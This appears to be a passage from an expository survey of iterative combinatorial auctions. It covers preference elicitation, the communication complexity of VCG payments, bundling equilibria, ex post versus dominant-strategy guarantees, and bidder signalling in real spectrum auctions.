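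Which design requires less information depends on the bidders. In the auctions of Mishra and Parkes, a bidder reveals her bundles in order of value, so she must reveal nine bundles before the tenth. Baranov expects his design to do better when bidders want balanced combinations of two similar goods, as he thinks they did in Ireland's 2012 spectrum auction, where they wanted similar amounts in the 800 MHz and 900 MHz bands. With item prices, such bidders mostly ask for balanced bundles, so the auctioneer seldom needs information about unbalanced ones.

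When agents are substitutes, Mishra and Parkes's auctions, which use personal bundle prices, need no further rounds once the allocation is settled, but Baranov's may. In one of his examples, one unit of A and two units of B are for sale to three bidders whose valuations all satisfy gross substitutes. The allocation is settled when both prices reach 3, but based on the estimates at that point, one winner would pay 5 instead of her VCG payment of 4, so the auction has to continue.

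## How much of their valuations must bidders reveal?

A bidder in a price-based auction discloses something about her valuation with every answer, but she never has to report the whole list. If she names bundle $S$ as her favourite at prices $p$, the auctioneer learns that

$$v(S) - p(S) \ge v(T) - p(T) \quad \text{for every other bundle } T.$$

The comparison covers every other bundle, including the empty one, so a single answer in a sale of ten items gives the auctioneer 1,023 inequalities, none of which determines the exact value of any bundle.

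The inequalities add up as prices change. If the bidder names $S$ at prices $p$ and then switches to $T$ at prices $p'$, the auctioneer has a lower and an upper limit on the difference between their values:

$$p(S) - p(T) \le v(S) - v(T) \le p'(S) - p'(T).$$

If the prices moved only a small step between the two answers, the limits almost coincide.

The auctioneer may need very few of these facts. When items A and B were priced at 2 each, Dana was indifferent between A and the pair, and Eli was indifferent between B and the pair. So B adds exactly 2 to what A is worth to Dana, and A adds exactly 2 to what B is worth to Eli. These two amounts are the VCG payments. In the sealed auction, Dana and Eli would have reported six numbers between them. Here the auctioneer learns that A is worth at least 2 to Dana, but not that it is worth 6.

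With one item worth 10 to Dana, 8 to Eli and 6 to Finn, the auctioneer can pick the right winner if she knows some price that Dana's value reaches and the other two values do not exceed. To charge the VCG payment as well, she needs to know that

$$v_{\text{Dana}} \ge 8, \quad v_{\text{Eli}} = 8, \quad v_{\text{Finn}} \le 8.$$

Eli's value has to be exact because it is what Dana pays. Parkes calls such a list a minimal information set because an auctioneer who relaxed any part of it could no longer be sure of the outcome. An English auction can collect exactly this information. Finn doesn't even have to bid, as long as Dana and Eli bid the price up to 8.

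Winners reveal less when they face more competition. In the sale to Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe, the auctioneer had to raise Yasmin's price for B to 40, her full value, to work out what Xavier should pay. If two more bidders joined, one willing to pay 25 for A and the other 25 for B, Xavier and Yasmin would each pay 25 in VCG. The auctioneer would need to know only that Xavier values A, and Yasmin values B, at 25 or more.

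### Why every efficient procedure finds prices

An auctioneer can ask bidders questions that aren't about prices, such as how they rank bundles or whether a bundle is worth more than 100. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that, whatever questions she asks, she can calculate CE prices from the answers once they make her certain that some allocation is efficient.

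Suppose she is certain that the allocation $S$ is efficient. Some valuations still fit everything that bidder $i$ has said. Set the price of each bundle $T$ for bidder $i$ at the most that $T$ could be worth to her over and above her own bundle:

$$p_i(T) = \max_{\text{possible } v_i} \big[ v_i(T) - v_i(S_i) \big].$$

Her own bundle then costs 0, and no other bundle can give her a larger gain. The seller earns 0 from $S$. If another allocation earned more, the auctioneer could pick for each bidder the possible valuation that sets the price of her bundle in that allocation. The other allocation would then have a higher total value than $S$, so the auctioneer could not have been certain that $S$ had the highest total value. Some prices may be negative, but adding the same amount to all of a bidder's prices can fix this without affecting the argument.

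Suppose the seller has learned only that the single item is worth at least 9 to Dana, at most 8 to Eli and at most 7 to Finn. Personal prices of 9, 8 and 7 are then CE prices. If she knew only that Dana's value was at least 7 and Eli's at most 8, then at prices of 7 and 8 she would prefer to sell to Eli, but she could not yet tell which of them should win.

The proof assumes that any valuation still possible for one bidder can be combined with any valuation still possible for another. This holds if each bidder answers from her own valuation alone. It would fail if Dana could truthfully say that she values the item more than Eli does, because the auctioneer would then know who should win without having found a price. Nisan and Segal call this condition by its standard name, privacy preservation, but point out that it doesn't limit what bidders disclose during the procedure. Parkes had proved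 a similar result in 2002 for a restricted set of questions.

Finding the VCG outcome takes more information. According to Parkes, he and Sébastien Lahaie proved in 2004 that a procedure finds the VCG outcome only if it also finds UCE prices, which remain CE prices when any one bidder leaves.

Neither result depends on incentives, since both hold even if every bidder answers honestly. They also hold if the auctioneer never announces or calculates the prices. Parkes concludes that because any procedure for the VCG outcome has to determine UCE prices, a designer may as well aim for them directly. Segal later extended the argument beyond auctions, showing that for a large class of collective choice rules, any procedure must find, for each person, a set of options from which she would pick the one chosen for the group.

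### The hardest cases

A list of CE prices can be as long as a list of a bidder's values for every bundle. Nisan and Segal show this with two bidders. Suppose Dana values A at 6, B at 3 and the pair at 8, while Ruth values A at 5, B at 2 and the pair at 8. Every allocation of both items has a total value of 8.

If the auctioneer gives A to Dana and B to Ruth, the auctioneer has to be sure that giving Dana both items would be no better. This requires an upper limit on what B would add for Dana that is no higher than the lower limit on what B is worth to Ruth. Both true values are 2, so both limits must be exactly 2. The same holds for every other allocation.

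Whatever Dana's valuation is, there could be a rival like this, who values each bundle at exactly what Dana would lose by giving it up. So with $m$ items, a procedure that always finds an efficient allocation must be able to convey $2^m - 1$ numbers, as many as one bidder's complete sealed report contains.

Accepting less than full efficiency does little to reduce how much bidders must reveal. If the auctioneer sells all the items as a single bundle to the higher of two bidders, the allocation achieves at least half the maximum total value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than half can take at least $\binom{m}{m/2}$ bits for $m$ items, which is more than 155 million for thirty items. They also construct probability distributions over valuations for which average communication grows exponentially with the number of items, although they don't claim that these distributions are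 realistic.

How much bidders must reveal depends on what is assumed about their valuations. Under gross substitutes, Nisan and Segal describe a way to find a nearly efficient allocation with a number of messages that grows only polynomially. If they assume only that an item adds less value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, the exponential bound still holds. With $m$ identical units, bidders may have to communicate $m$ numbers to reach exact efficiency, but getting within any fixed percentage of it takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of $m$.

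Rounds therefore cannot reduce the effort in the hardest cases. In easier ones, the auctioneer can stop as soon as she knows enough, whereas a sealed auction always requires bidders to reveal their full valuations. In *An Iterative Generalized Vickrey Auction*, Parkes tested how much this saves, using an auction that finds the allocation before it works out the payments. He estimated that bidders in one set of simulated sales had revealed 77% of the information about their values when the auction settled the allocation and 83% when it settled the payments, a modest saving.

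Researchers have also borrowed from learning theory, which studies how to identify an unknown function by asking questions about it. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, point out that an auctioneer's goal is easier than learning each valuation completely, since she needs only a good allocation. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, convert learning algorithms into elicitation procedures that ask a polynomial number of questions. Given the exponential bound for unrestricted valuations, such savings are possible only if the valuations have some simple structure.

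An auction with rounds may even need more communication than a sealed one. *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2022) considers one item and values that each take $k$ bits to write down. In a sealed auction, $n$ bidders send $nk$ bits. In an English auction, each bidder sends one bit per round to say whether she is still in, but the price may have to pass through every possible value, which takes up to $n2^k$ bits.

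To avoid this, they let the auctioneer choose each new price by holding a small second-price auction among a random sample of the remaining bidders. She announces the resulting price to everyone. Most bidders drop out at once, and as the number of bidders grows, the average bidder sends only slightly more than one bit.

### What it costs to work out the payments

Computing the payments that give bidders a reason to be truthful can take far more communication than choosing the winners. In *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, Dobzinski and Ron (2020) trace the question of how much more to Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal, who proved in 2009 that if $k$ bits are enough to choose the outcome, $2^k - 1$ bits are enough to choose it and set the payments. The largest gap Fadel and Segal found for this setting was one extra bit, and they left open whether the gap could be exponential.

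Dobzinski and Ron show that it can. In their construction, Alice has a private number and Bob has a private table that assigns an outcome to each number she might send, with better outcomes for higher numbers. The outcome is easy to find because Alice can send her number in $k+1$ bits and Bob can look up the outcome in his table.

Her payment is much harder to determine. For honesty to be her best choice, her payment must reflect what she would have received for every lower number she could have sent, so it depends on Bob's whole table. Each possible table leads to a different price for the best outcome, and there are so many tables that specifying the price takes at least $2^k$ bits.

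The number of possible prices explains the whole gap when there are two players, but with three players, payments can be hard to compute even if there are few possible prices. In another example, Bob and Charlie each hold a string of bits. The outcome depends on one position in the two strings, but Alice's payment depends on how many positions hold a 1 in both.

Dobzinski and Ron admit that these rules are contrived, but they use Bob's table to build a sale of $m$ identical units. Finding an efficient allocation in this sale takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of $m$, while any truthful mechanism that always finds one needs a number proportional to $m$. The example relies on a very large set of possible values. When the set is small enough, Fadel and Segal's results imply that truthfulness increases the communication needed in efficient auctions by at most a factor proportional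 to the number of bidders.

Random payments can remove most of the need to reveal extra information in cases like Alice's. The auctioneer draws one lower number at random, asks Bob what Alice would have received for it, and bases the payment on his answer. Alice pays the right amount on average, so honesty is still her best choice if she cares only about her average gain.

### Questions that affect only someone else's payment

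Some of the information needed for VCG payments comes from bidders who have nothing to gain or lose by their answers. For example, Yasmin's last answers affected only what Xavier paid.

Iwasaki, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *VCG-equivalent in Expectation Mechanism*, prove that an auctioneer sometimes can't avoid such questions. In their example, Felix wants only item A, Greta wants only item B, and Henrik wants both and would pay 9 for the pair. Felix and Greta can each have a value of 2, 4, 6 or 8. If both values are 8, Felix and Greta win, and each should pay 9 minus the other's value, which is 1. To charge these amounts, the auctioneer has to learn that both values are exactly 8.

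Suppose the auctioneer confirms Greta's value first. Felix is then certain to win, because even 2 + 8 is more than 9, and he will pay 1 whatever he says. His answers to any further questions about his value can affect only Greta. If the auctioneer confirms Felix's value first, Greta is in the same position.

Iwasaki and colleagues warn that Felix may answer at random because he doesn't care, or may prefer a particular answer for reasons outside the auction. A winner who admits to a high value reveals a large profit, which could weaken its position with subcontractors or attract public criticism.

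Bidders in a charity auction may want to look generous. Suppose the price falls until one bidder stops it and wins, then keeps falling until a second bidder stops it, which sets the winner's payment. The second bidder pays nothing no matter when she stops the price, so if she wants to look generous, she will stop it right after the winner does.

One remedy is to keep bidders from knowing when the auctioneer has settled the allocation and started collecting information for the payments. In Parkes's auction, which builds on his work with Lyle Ungar, the auctioneer does this by using dummy bidders to keep the competition going.

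Suppose Felix values item A at 10, Greta values item B at 10, and Henrik values the pair at 15. The bidding settles the allocation when Felix's price for A is 7, Greta's price for B is 8, and Henrik's price for the pair is 15. In VCG, Felix and Greta would each pay 5. To calculate those payments, the auctioneer needs to know how high Felix and Greta would each bid, but neither has a reason to bid higher once Henrik drops out.

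The auctioneer therefore adds a dummy bidder who takes over Henrik's bidding and is willing to pay much more. Felix and Greta keep raising their bids until Greta drops out at 10. A second dummy then takes over from Greta, and Felix also drops out at 10. Greta's price has risen by 2 since the allocation was settled, so the auctioneer takes 2 off Felix's price of 7. Felix's price has risen by 3, so the auctioneer takes 3 off Greta's price of 8, and each of them pays 5.

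If Greta's value had been 20, the auctioneer would have stopped raising her price at 15. Felix's payment would have fallen to 0 by then, so the auctioneer wouldn't have needed to know how much more Greta was willing to pay.

Parkes proved that this auction reaches the VCG payments only in special cases, such as when each bidder wants one item. In his simulations of other cases, the payments approached those of VCG as the price steps became smaller. The method also depends on secrecy, and Iwasaki and colleagues object that a government selling public property such as spectrum should let everyone see how the sale works.

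One proposal is for the auctioneer to ask only the questions she needs to find the efficient allocation, and to skip those needed only to calculate payments. Each winner then pays her average VCG payment over all the values that the other bidders could still have, given their answers.

Suppose Henrik's value is 9, and the auctioneer has learned that Felix's value is 6 or 8 and Greta's is 4, 6 or 8. Felix and Greta win in every case. Felix's VCG payment would be 5, 3 or 1, depending on Greta's value, so he pays the average, 3. Greta's would be 3 or 1, depending on Felix's value, so she pays the average, 2.

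Iwasaki and colleagues prove that some procedure of this kind always avoids questions without a stake, finds an efficient allocation, and never leaves an honest bidder with a loss. But honest answers are now best only on average, given what each bidder believes about the others. If Felix's value is 8 and he learns from an outside source that Greta's is also 8, he can pretend his value is 2, still win, and pay 1 instead of 3.

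They also designed a rising-price version for a planned sale of mobile spectrum in Japan, where some carriers could use a single lot and others needed two. In an example with two lots, two carriers want one lot each, which they value at 3 and 7, and two carriers need both lots, which they value at 5 and 9. The auction ends when the last carrier that needs both lots drops out. By then the auctioneer knows that the carrier with a value of 7 values its lot at 7 or more, and she doesn't ask how much more.

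If values of 7, 8, 9 and 10 are equally likely, the other winner should pay 2, 1, 0 or 0 respectively, so the auctioneer charges it the average, 0.75. The winner's exact VCG payment would be 2.

Everyone has to agree on these probabilities in advance, and Iwasaki and colleagues concede that bidders would find the payments hard to understand.

### Reporting less in a sealed auction

Bidders can also reveal less in an auction without rounds. In the ordinary sealed-bid VCG auction, reporting honestly and completely is always a best strategy, but not necessarily the only one. Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001), in *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, study bidders who report their true values only for a certain family of bundles. For any other bundle, a bidder reports the value of the most valuable bundle in the family that is contained in it.

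They prove that reporting this way is an ex post equilibrium for any number of bidders exactly when the family is a quasi-field. A quasi-field contains the empty bundle, the complement of each of its bundles (all the remaining items), and the union of any two of its bundles that share no items.

If all but one bidder report only on bundles in the family, the auctioneer can trim each of their bundles to a member of the family without lowering its reported value. The trimmed bundles don't overlap, so their union is in the family, and so is the bundle of all the leftover items. The remaining bidder can have that whole bundle, and she has already reported its true value, so she would gain nothing by reporting on other bundles too.

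Otherwise, a bidder can gain by reporting her value for a bundle outside the family. Suppose the items are A, B, C and D, and the family contains A, D, ABC, BCD, ABCD and the empty bundle. One bidder wants only A, another wants only D, and a third wants B and C together. If the third bidder reports values only for bundles in the family, she seems to need A or D as well, so the auctioneer may give A and D to the other two and leave B and C unsold. By reporting her value for BC, she would get both for free.

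The simplest way to build a quasi-field is to group the items into lots and treat each lot as one item. With thirty items in ten lots of three, a bidder reports 1,023 numbers instead of more than a billion.

Reporting values only for whole lots can reduce efficiency. If one bidder wants only A and another wants only B, but both report a value only for the pair, one of them gets both items and the other gets nothing. When all m items form a single lot, the best possible total value can be up to m times the value achieved. With ten lots of three items each, Holzman and colleagues' bound is nine times. These bounds cover all possible valuations, and the loss may be much smaller in practice.

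The seller may earn more when bidders report only part of their valuations. Suppose two bidders want different items, and each values their item at 1. If both report honestly and completely, the seller earns nothing, because neither bidder reduces the value the other can get. If both report only their value for the pair, they compete for it and the winner pays 1. But with two such bidders for each item, the seller earns 2 from complete reports and 1 from reports on the pair alone.

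Tennenholtz, in *Ex-Post Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions*, thinks bidders may well end up in a bundling equilibrium, because nobody can bid honestly when that requires reporting a billion numbers. He cites Holzman and Monderer's proof that, with three or more bidders, bundling equilibria are the only ex post equilibria of the VCG auction. For two bidders, *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (Rozen and Smorodinsky, 2018) describes an equilibrium in which one bidder reports values for A and for the pair AB, while the other reports values for B and for AB.

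Rozen and Smorodinsky also find that people cannot shorten their reports when VCG is used for other collective decisions, such as where to build a library, if their valuations can take any form. In every ex post equilibrium, people then report essentially complete and honest valuations. Short reports work if everyone knows in advance which option each person likes best. This is true in auctions, where no outcome is better for a bidder than getting everything. With short reports, however, the total value achieved can be as low as the best possible total divided by the number of people.

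### Values that are costly to work out

So far, bidders have known their own values and only had to communicate them, but in some sales working out a value is the hard part. Parkes gives the example of delivery companies that bid for packages. A company's value for a set of packages is what it would earn by delivering them minus the cost, and to find the cost it has to plan routes for its vans around the deliveries it has already promised. Even for a single set, this routing problem can be too hard to solve exactly.

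In a sealed auction, a company has to calculate its value for every set of packages before it bids. If it submits rough estimates, it may win the wrong bundle, and the allocation may be inefficient. The company could send the auctioneer a program that calculates its values, but the auctioneer would then have to do the calculations. Parkes also doubts that companies would hand over so much information.

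When a company responds to prices, it often needs only rough limits on its values. Suppose it knows that bundle A is worth between 20 and 30 and bundle B between 5 and 12. If A costs 10 and B costs 8, it gains at least 10 from A and at most 4 from B, so it can bid for A without further work. If A costs 18 and B costs 6, it could gain 2 to 12 from A, while B could bring anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 6. It then has to plan routes more carefully, but only until one bundle is clearly better. A quick search for a workable route gives a lower limit on the value, and a simplified problem that ignores some constraints gives an upper limit.

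In an English auction for one item, Dana never has to work out whether the item is worth 10 or 15 to her, and Finn can stop working out his value once he knows it is less than 8.

This saving is smaller when the auctioneer also needs information for VCG payments. She may have to keep raising a winner's price until it is close to the winner's full value, and rough limits on that value are then no longer enough. A winner whose own payment is already settled would have to solve a hard routing problem just to set a competitor's payment, so it has good reason to guess.

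## Is truthful bidding as safe in an iterative auction as in VCG?

Truthful bidding is not quite as safe in an iterative auction. In VCG, a bidder does best to report her true values whatever the others bid. When an iterative auction ends in the VCG payments, straightforward bidding is usually only an ex post equilibrium, so it is guaranteed to be her best strategy only if the others bid straightforwardly too.

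Truthful bidding is less safe in an iterative auction than in VCG, but the gap is smaller than it sounds. In an ex post equilibrium, truthful bidding is a bidder's best response whatever valuations the others have, as long as they bid straightforwardly. It is still her best response if a rival bids straightforwardly for a false valuation, because he acts just like an honest bidder with that valuation. Truthful bidding may stop being her best response if a rival's answers depend on hers.

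*On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives a simple example of a second-price auction in which the bidders announce their bids one after another. The first bidder values the item at 10. Her rival plans to bid 9 if she bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If she bids truthfully, she wins and pays 9, but if she bids 11, she wins and pays nothing. Her rival could not carry out this plan with sealed bids, because he would not see her bid before choosing his own.

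He could not carry it out in a continuously rising auction for one item either. While the price is below her value, her only alternative to staying in is to leave, and then she wins nothing however he responds. With two units, she can also ask for just one.

### A rival who reacts

Suppose Lena values each of two identical units at 10. The auctioneer uses Ausubel's clinching rule, under which a bidder pays, for each unit she wins, the price at which her rivals gave it up. Lena's rival, Marco, asks for two units at the start. If Lena has cut her demand to one unit by the time the price reaches 1, he cuts his to one as well. Otherwise he keeps asking for two until the price reaches 20.

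If Lena bids straightforwardly, she asks for two units until the price reaches 10, then drops out and wins nothing. If she asks for one unit from the start, Marco cuts his demand when the price reaches 1, the auction ends, and she gets a unit for 1, a gain of 9.

Asking for one unit is not safe either. If her rival bid straightforwardly and valued each unit at 5, Lena could win both units at 5 each by bidding straightforwardly too.

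| Lena's strategy | Her gain against Marco | Her gain against the straightforward rival |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward bidding | 0 | 10 |
| One unit from the start | 9 | 5 |

Both rivals ask for two units until the price reaches 1, so Lena can't tell them apart when she has to decide. She can't correct a mistake later, because Ausubel's rules forbid a bidder to raise her demand as the price rises. She therefore has no dominant strategy. *A Simplified Analysis of the Ascending Auction to Sell a Matroid Base* (Peis and Rieken, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a different auction that charges VCG payments. In its example, a bidder must make her first decision without knowing whether her rival will respond kindly or spitefully.

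### Bids that no valuation explains

Even the weaker guarantee needs more care than designers often give it. The usual argument, borrowed from the revelation principle, is that whatever a bidder does, she looks like a straightforward bidder with some valuation, perhaps a false one. The auction then gives her the VCG outcome for that valuation, and a false report never helps in VCG.

De Vries and colleagues point out two gaps in this argument. A bidder may bid in a way that is inconsistent with any valuation, so no VCG report corresponds to what she did. Or she may bid as if she had a valuation for which the auction does not reach the VCG payments.

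A bidder can contradict herself in Peis and Rieken's auction, where the prices of all items rise together and bidders announce which of their items they would not buy at a higher price. Suppose that at a price of 2 she announces this about one of her two items but not the other. A competitor then withdraws, which entitles her to one of the two at that price, and the auctioneer asks which she values more. If she names the item she would not buy at a higher price, no valuation fits both her announcement and her answer.

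De Vries and colleagues close this gap with rules for their own auction with personal bundle prices. Once a bidder has asked for a bundle, she must keep asking for it and ask for every larger bundle that contains it. Honest bidders do both anyway in that auction, and anyone who obeys the rules bids as an honest bidder with some valuation would.

The argument is similar to Gul and Stacchetti's for item prices. The auction never charges a bidder less than the VCG payment, so a bidder can't gain by bidding as if it had a different valuation, as long as honest bidding leads to the VCG payments.

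Some auctions don't need such rules. In Peis and Rieken's auction, if the other bidders are truthful, a bidder can always replace an inconsistent strategy with a consistent one that has the same outcome. Truthful bidding is at least as good for the bidder as that consistent strategy, so it is also at least as good as the inconsistent one.

Consistency rules do not stop Marco from adapting his bids to Lena's demand. He looks like a bidder whose second unit is worth 1 if he cuts his demand at a price of 1, and like a bidder who values each unit at 20 if he asks for two units until the price reaches 20. The auctioneer can check that his answers fit some valuation, but not that he settled on it before he saw Lena's demand.

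The rules can also be hard to enforce. To prove that a bidder has broken them, the auctioneer may have to show that no valuation could explain her bids. Brero and Lahaie (2018), in *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions*, note that a bidding error or a garbled message can also produce bids that no valuation explains. Their auctioneer therefore treats each answer as probably right instead of certainly right.

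Activity rules are simpler and serve a related purpose. Ausubel requires only that a bidder never ask for more units as the price rises. Without this rule, a bidder could hide her interest until the auction was about to close. Clinching also depends on the rule, since a bidder is sure of a unit only if her rivals can't raise their demand again later.

### Programs that bid for the bidders

Parkes and Ungar (2000), in *Preventing Strategic Manipulation in Iterative Auctions*, propose that bidders take part only through proxy agents, programs like those in Ausubel and Milgrom's auction. A bidder can lie to her program about her values, but she can't make it depart from straightforward bidding. As in the revelation principle, bidders report their values and the programs act on them, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy if each program follows a fixed valuation and the auction reaches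 the VCG payments.

If bidders give their programs complete valuations before the auction starts, the rounds become a calculation inside the auctioneer's computer. *Ascending Proxy Auctions* describes the simplest version of such an auction as a direct revelation mechanism. Parkes and Ungar reject this option because it destroys many of the advantages of holding an auction in rounds.

Some iterative auctions let bidders give partial information to programs that bid for them, and add to it later as long as it doesn't contradict what they said before. In an auction of one item, Dana might tell her program that the item is worth between 9 and 12 to her. The program bids while the price is below 9. If the price goes above 9, Dana has to give a narrower range, and if it goes above the top of her range, the program stops bidding. If the last other bidder drops out at 8, Dana wins without having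 worked out her value any further.

Parkes and Ungar state that truth remains a dominant strategy in this version. That holds for one item, but it does not follow for two units if bidders can see one another's demand. Marco could tell his program that his second unit is worth between 1 and 20. When the price passes 1 and the program asks for a narrower range, he could answer either 1 or 20 depending on Lena's demand, since both are consistent with his original range. To prevent this, the auctioneer must either collect complete valuations at the start or hide Lena's demand from him.

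### Hiding the bids

Ausubel works out how the guarantee differs when the auctioneer reveals every bid, only the total demand, or only whether the auction is still open.

In all three cases, straightforward bidding is what he calls an ex post perfect equilibrium. This is stronger than an ordinary ex post equilibrium because it applies from every point in the auction onwards. Even after someone has made a mistake, straightforward bidding is best for the rest of the auction if the others bid straightforwardly from then on.

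If bidders learn only whether the auction is still open, straightforward bidding is a dominant strategy, as truthful bidding is in VCG. Marco can't react to Lena's demand if he never sees it. Publishing only the total demand would still let him react, because with two bidders he can subtract his own demand to find Lena's.

Open bidding also makes it harder to rule out other equilibria. In one of Ausubel's examples, two bidders compete for two units. One values a first unit at 4 and a second at 2, and the other values them at 3 and 1. If both bid straightforwardly, each wins a unit, and they pay 1 and 2 respectively. But they could each ask for a single unit from the start and pay nothing, and neither could gain by asking for more.

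VCG also has this equilibrium, in which both bidders report that a second unit is worth nothing to them. But a bidder has a good reason not to make this false report, since it never earns her more than the truth and sometimes earns her less. In the open auction she can't be sure that the truth earns her at least as much, because a rival like Marco might reward her for asking for less.

Ausubel recovers the argument with a longer chain of reasoning. He assumes that each bidder might have any pattern of falling values up to some maximum, even if most patterns are very unlikely. In the example, a bidder who wants one unit then has no reason to give it up early. A bidder who knows this has no reason to cut her demand from two units to one too soon when her rival is down to one. Knowing that, she also has no reason to do so while her rival still asks for two. This leaves only straightforward bidding,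 but each bidder has to trust that the others have reasoned the same way.

When bidders' values depend on what others know, hiding bids keeps bidders from learning from each other and may make them bid more cautiously. Economists often recommend open auctions for this reason. Ausubel shows that, in a symmetric model with such values, the open version of his auction can earn the seller more than a sealed-bid VCG auction.

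### Signals between bidders

Lena can profit from Marco's plan only if she knows about it. Klemperer (2002) describes in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* how real bidders have told each other about such plans.

In an American spectrum auction in 1996 and 1997, U.S. West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West then outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa in which it had shown no interest before, bidding $313,378 and $62,378 when most bids were in whole thousands of dollars. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to lot 378 and gave up Rochester. McLeod also won back the lead in Iowa, so U.S. West paid nothing for its retaliatory bids.

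In 1999 the German government auctioned ten blocks of spectrum, and each new bid on a block had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Since 18.18 plus 10% is almost exactly 20, its rival T-Mobil took the bids as an offer to divide the blocks equally at 20 million. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the first five blocks and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds.

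Bidders can also communicate outside the auction. When the Netherlands sold mobile licences in 2000, six companies competed for five licences, and none could win more than one. Telfort sent Versatel a letter threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding, and Versatel stopped. Klemperer points out that a government can hardly punish a bidder in this situation. Excluding the offender would end the auction at once, and a fine large enough to deter anyone might have to be hundreds of millions of euros.

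In all three sales the winners paid their final bids, so they had reason to hold back even without signals. Sealed bids do not always prevent collusion either. Klemperer explains that in a sealed auction with one price for all winners, bidders can agree on shares and bid very high prices for quantities below those shares. If one of them takes more than her share, the others win less than theirs, and their very high bids set the price everyone pays.

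Lavi and Oren show that a signal can also make an auction more efficient. In their example with Ivan and Jana, straightforward bidding raised the price of item *b* from 2 to 3 because Ivan kept switching between the two items. In their proposed equilibrium, the bidders exchange a one-bit message when Ivan is about to start switching, and he stops asking for *b*. Both bidders keep competing for *a* until Jana gives it up at 9. Ivan pays 9 and Jana pays 2, as in VCG.

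The message costs Ivan nothing, since he would have paid 9 for *a* anyway. It also works when Ivan has the lower values and Jana wins both items. She then pays 10.25, her VCG payment, instead of 10.50.

Bidders can't solve the problem by telling each other their values before the auction, because a bidder who gave up an item too soon would let her rival take it for almost nothing, as in Lavi and Oren's impossibility proof. Lavi and Oren's equilibrium covers only two substitutable items, and the inefficient equilibria that others have found in such auctions remain possible. An auctioneer who distrusts private messages could include a question about bidders' values in the auction rules.

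### What a dominant strategy costs in communication

*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) proves that sometimes no procedure can protect bidders against rivals like Marco without requiring long reports.

In their example, an auctioneer must divide, say, thirty items equally between two bidders. Alice cares about only one way of splitting the items, in which she values one half at 4 and the other at 1. Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0 in each of the roughly 78 million possible splits. The efficient outcome uses Alice's split, giving Bob the half he wants and Alice the other.

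This takes very little communication and no payments. Alice names her split without saying which half she prefers, and Bob chooses a half. Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice because the halves of any other split are worth nothing to her.

Suppose Alice and Bob divide two separate sets of thirty items, and Alice names a split for each. If Bob just takes the halves he wants, she should still be honest. But he could plan to leave her the worse half of both sets if she names her true splits, and the better half of the first set if she lies about the second. She would then gain 1 + 1 = 2 by being honest and 4 + 0 = 4 by lying.

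Rubinstein and colleagues prove that making honesty a dominant strategy here requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items, whereas making it an ex post equilibrium requires only linear growth. The gap can never be more than exponential, because bidders can always replace a multi-round procedure with a single round of simultaneous reports that is at most exponentially longer. In a single round, bidders have no earlier reports to react to, so the two guarantees are the same.

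The gap depends on the number of bidders and the valuations they might have. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) shows that with two bidders and unrestricted valuations, any ex post procedure that uses $c$ bits for $m$ items can be turned into a dominant-strategy one that uses at most $3c + 2m$ bits. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that this fails with three bidders, where the number of bits needed can be exponential.

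They also find large gaps, even with only two bidders, in two kinds of sale that researchers had considered easy. If a seller has $m$ identical units and each extra unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before, an efficient ex post procedure needs a number of bits polynomial in $\log m$, while a dominant-strategy procedure needs a number at least proportional to $m \log m$. For different items under gross substitutes, the number of bits needed is polynomial in the number of items for an ex post procedure and exponential for a dominant-strategy procedure.

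Settling for an approximate answer solves the problem for identical units. Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy procedure that needs little communication and comes within any chosen percentage of the highest total value. For $m$ different items with unrestricted valuations, a deterministic dominant-strategy procedure with polynomial communication can't guarantee much more than a fraction $1/m$ of the highest total. A randomized one can guarantee a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about the best possible with polynomial communication even if bidders are honest.

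These results assume that every bidder sees every message, so they don't cover Ausubel's result that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy when bids are hidden. Dobzinski and colleagues mostly leave the case where bidders communicate privately with the auctioneer for future work.

Giving bidders an incentive to be truthful can also require far more communication than assuming they are honest. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) studies three bidders who each either want one particular bundle or never value a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. If the bidders are honest, a polynomial amount of communication is enough to guarantee half of the highest total value. A truthful procedure without randomness needs an exponential amount to guarantee even 36.6%.

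### When bidders know each other's values

If bidders know one another well, an auctioneer may not need truthful answers. Sano (2016), in *Iterative Revelation Mechanisms*, studies procedures in which a planner offers people prices, they answer only yes or no, and each pays the highest price she has accepted.

In his example, a government is considering a bridge that costs 20 and is worth 15 to one person and 9 to another. The government first proposes that each pay 10, and the second person refuses. It then proposes 11 and 9, and both accept. But the second person had a reason to refuse 9 as well, since she might then have been offered a lower price.

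Sano assumes that the people know each other's values and only the planner does not. He proves that the procedure then has a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the procedure onwards, and that its outcome is efficient. In this equilibrium, people misstate their values, but the outcome is the same as if they had been honest. This holds whatever order the planner offers the prices in, so she can skip the extra questions needed to compute VCG payments.

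The result assumes that each person sorts outcomes into good and bad and values all the good ones equally. It also gives no guarantee when people are unsure of each other's values. Sano shows that prices must ascend if the planner wants an ex post equilibrium and still charges people the highest price they accepted. With one item and two buyers, the English auction is the only efficient procedure of this kind.

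### Is an ex post equilibrium good enough?

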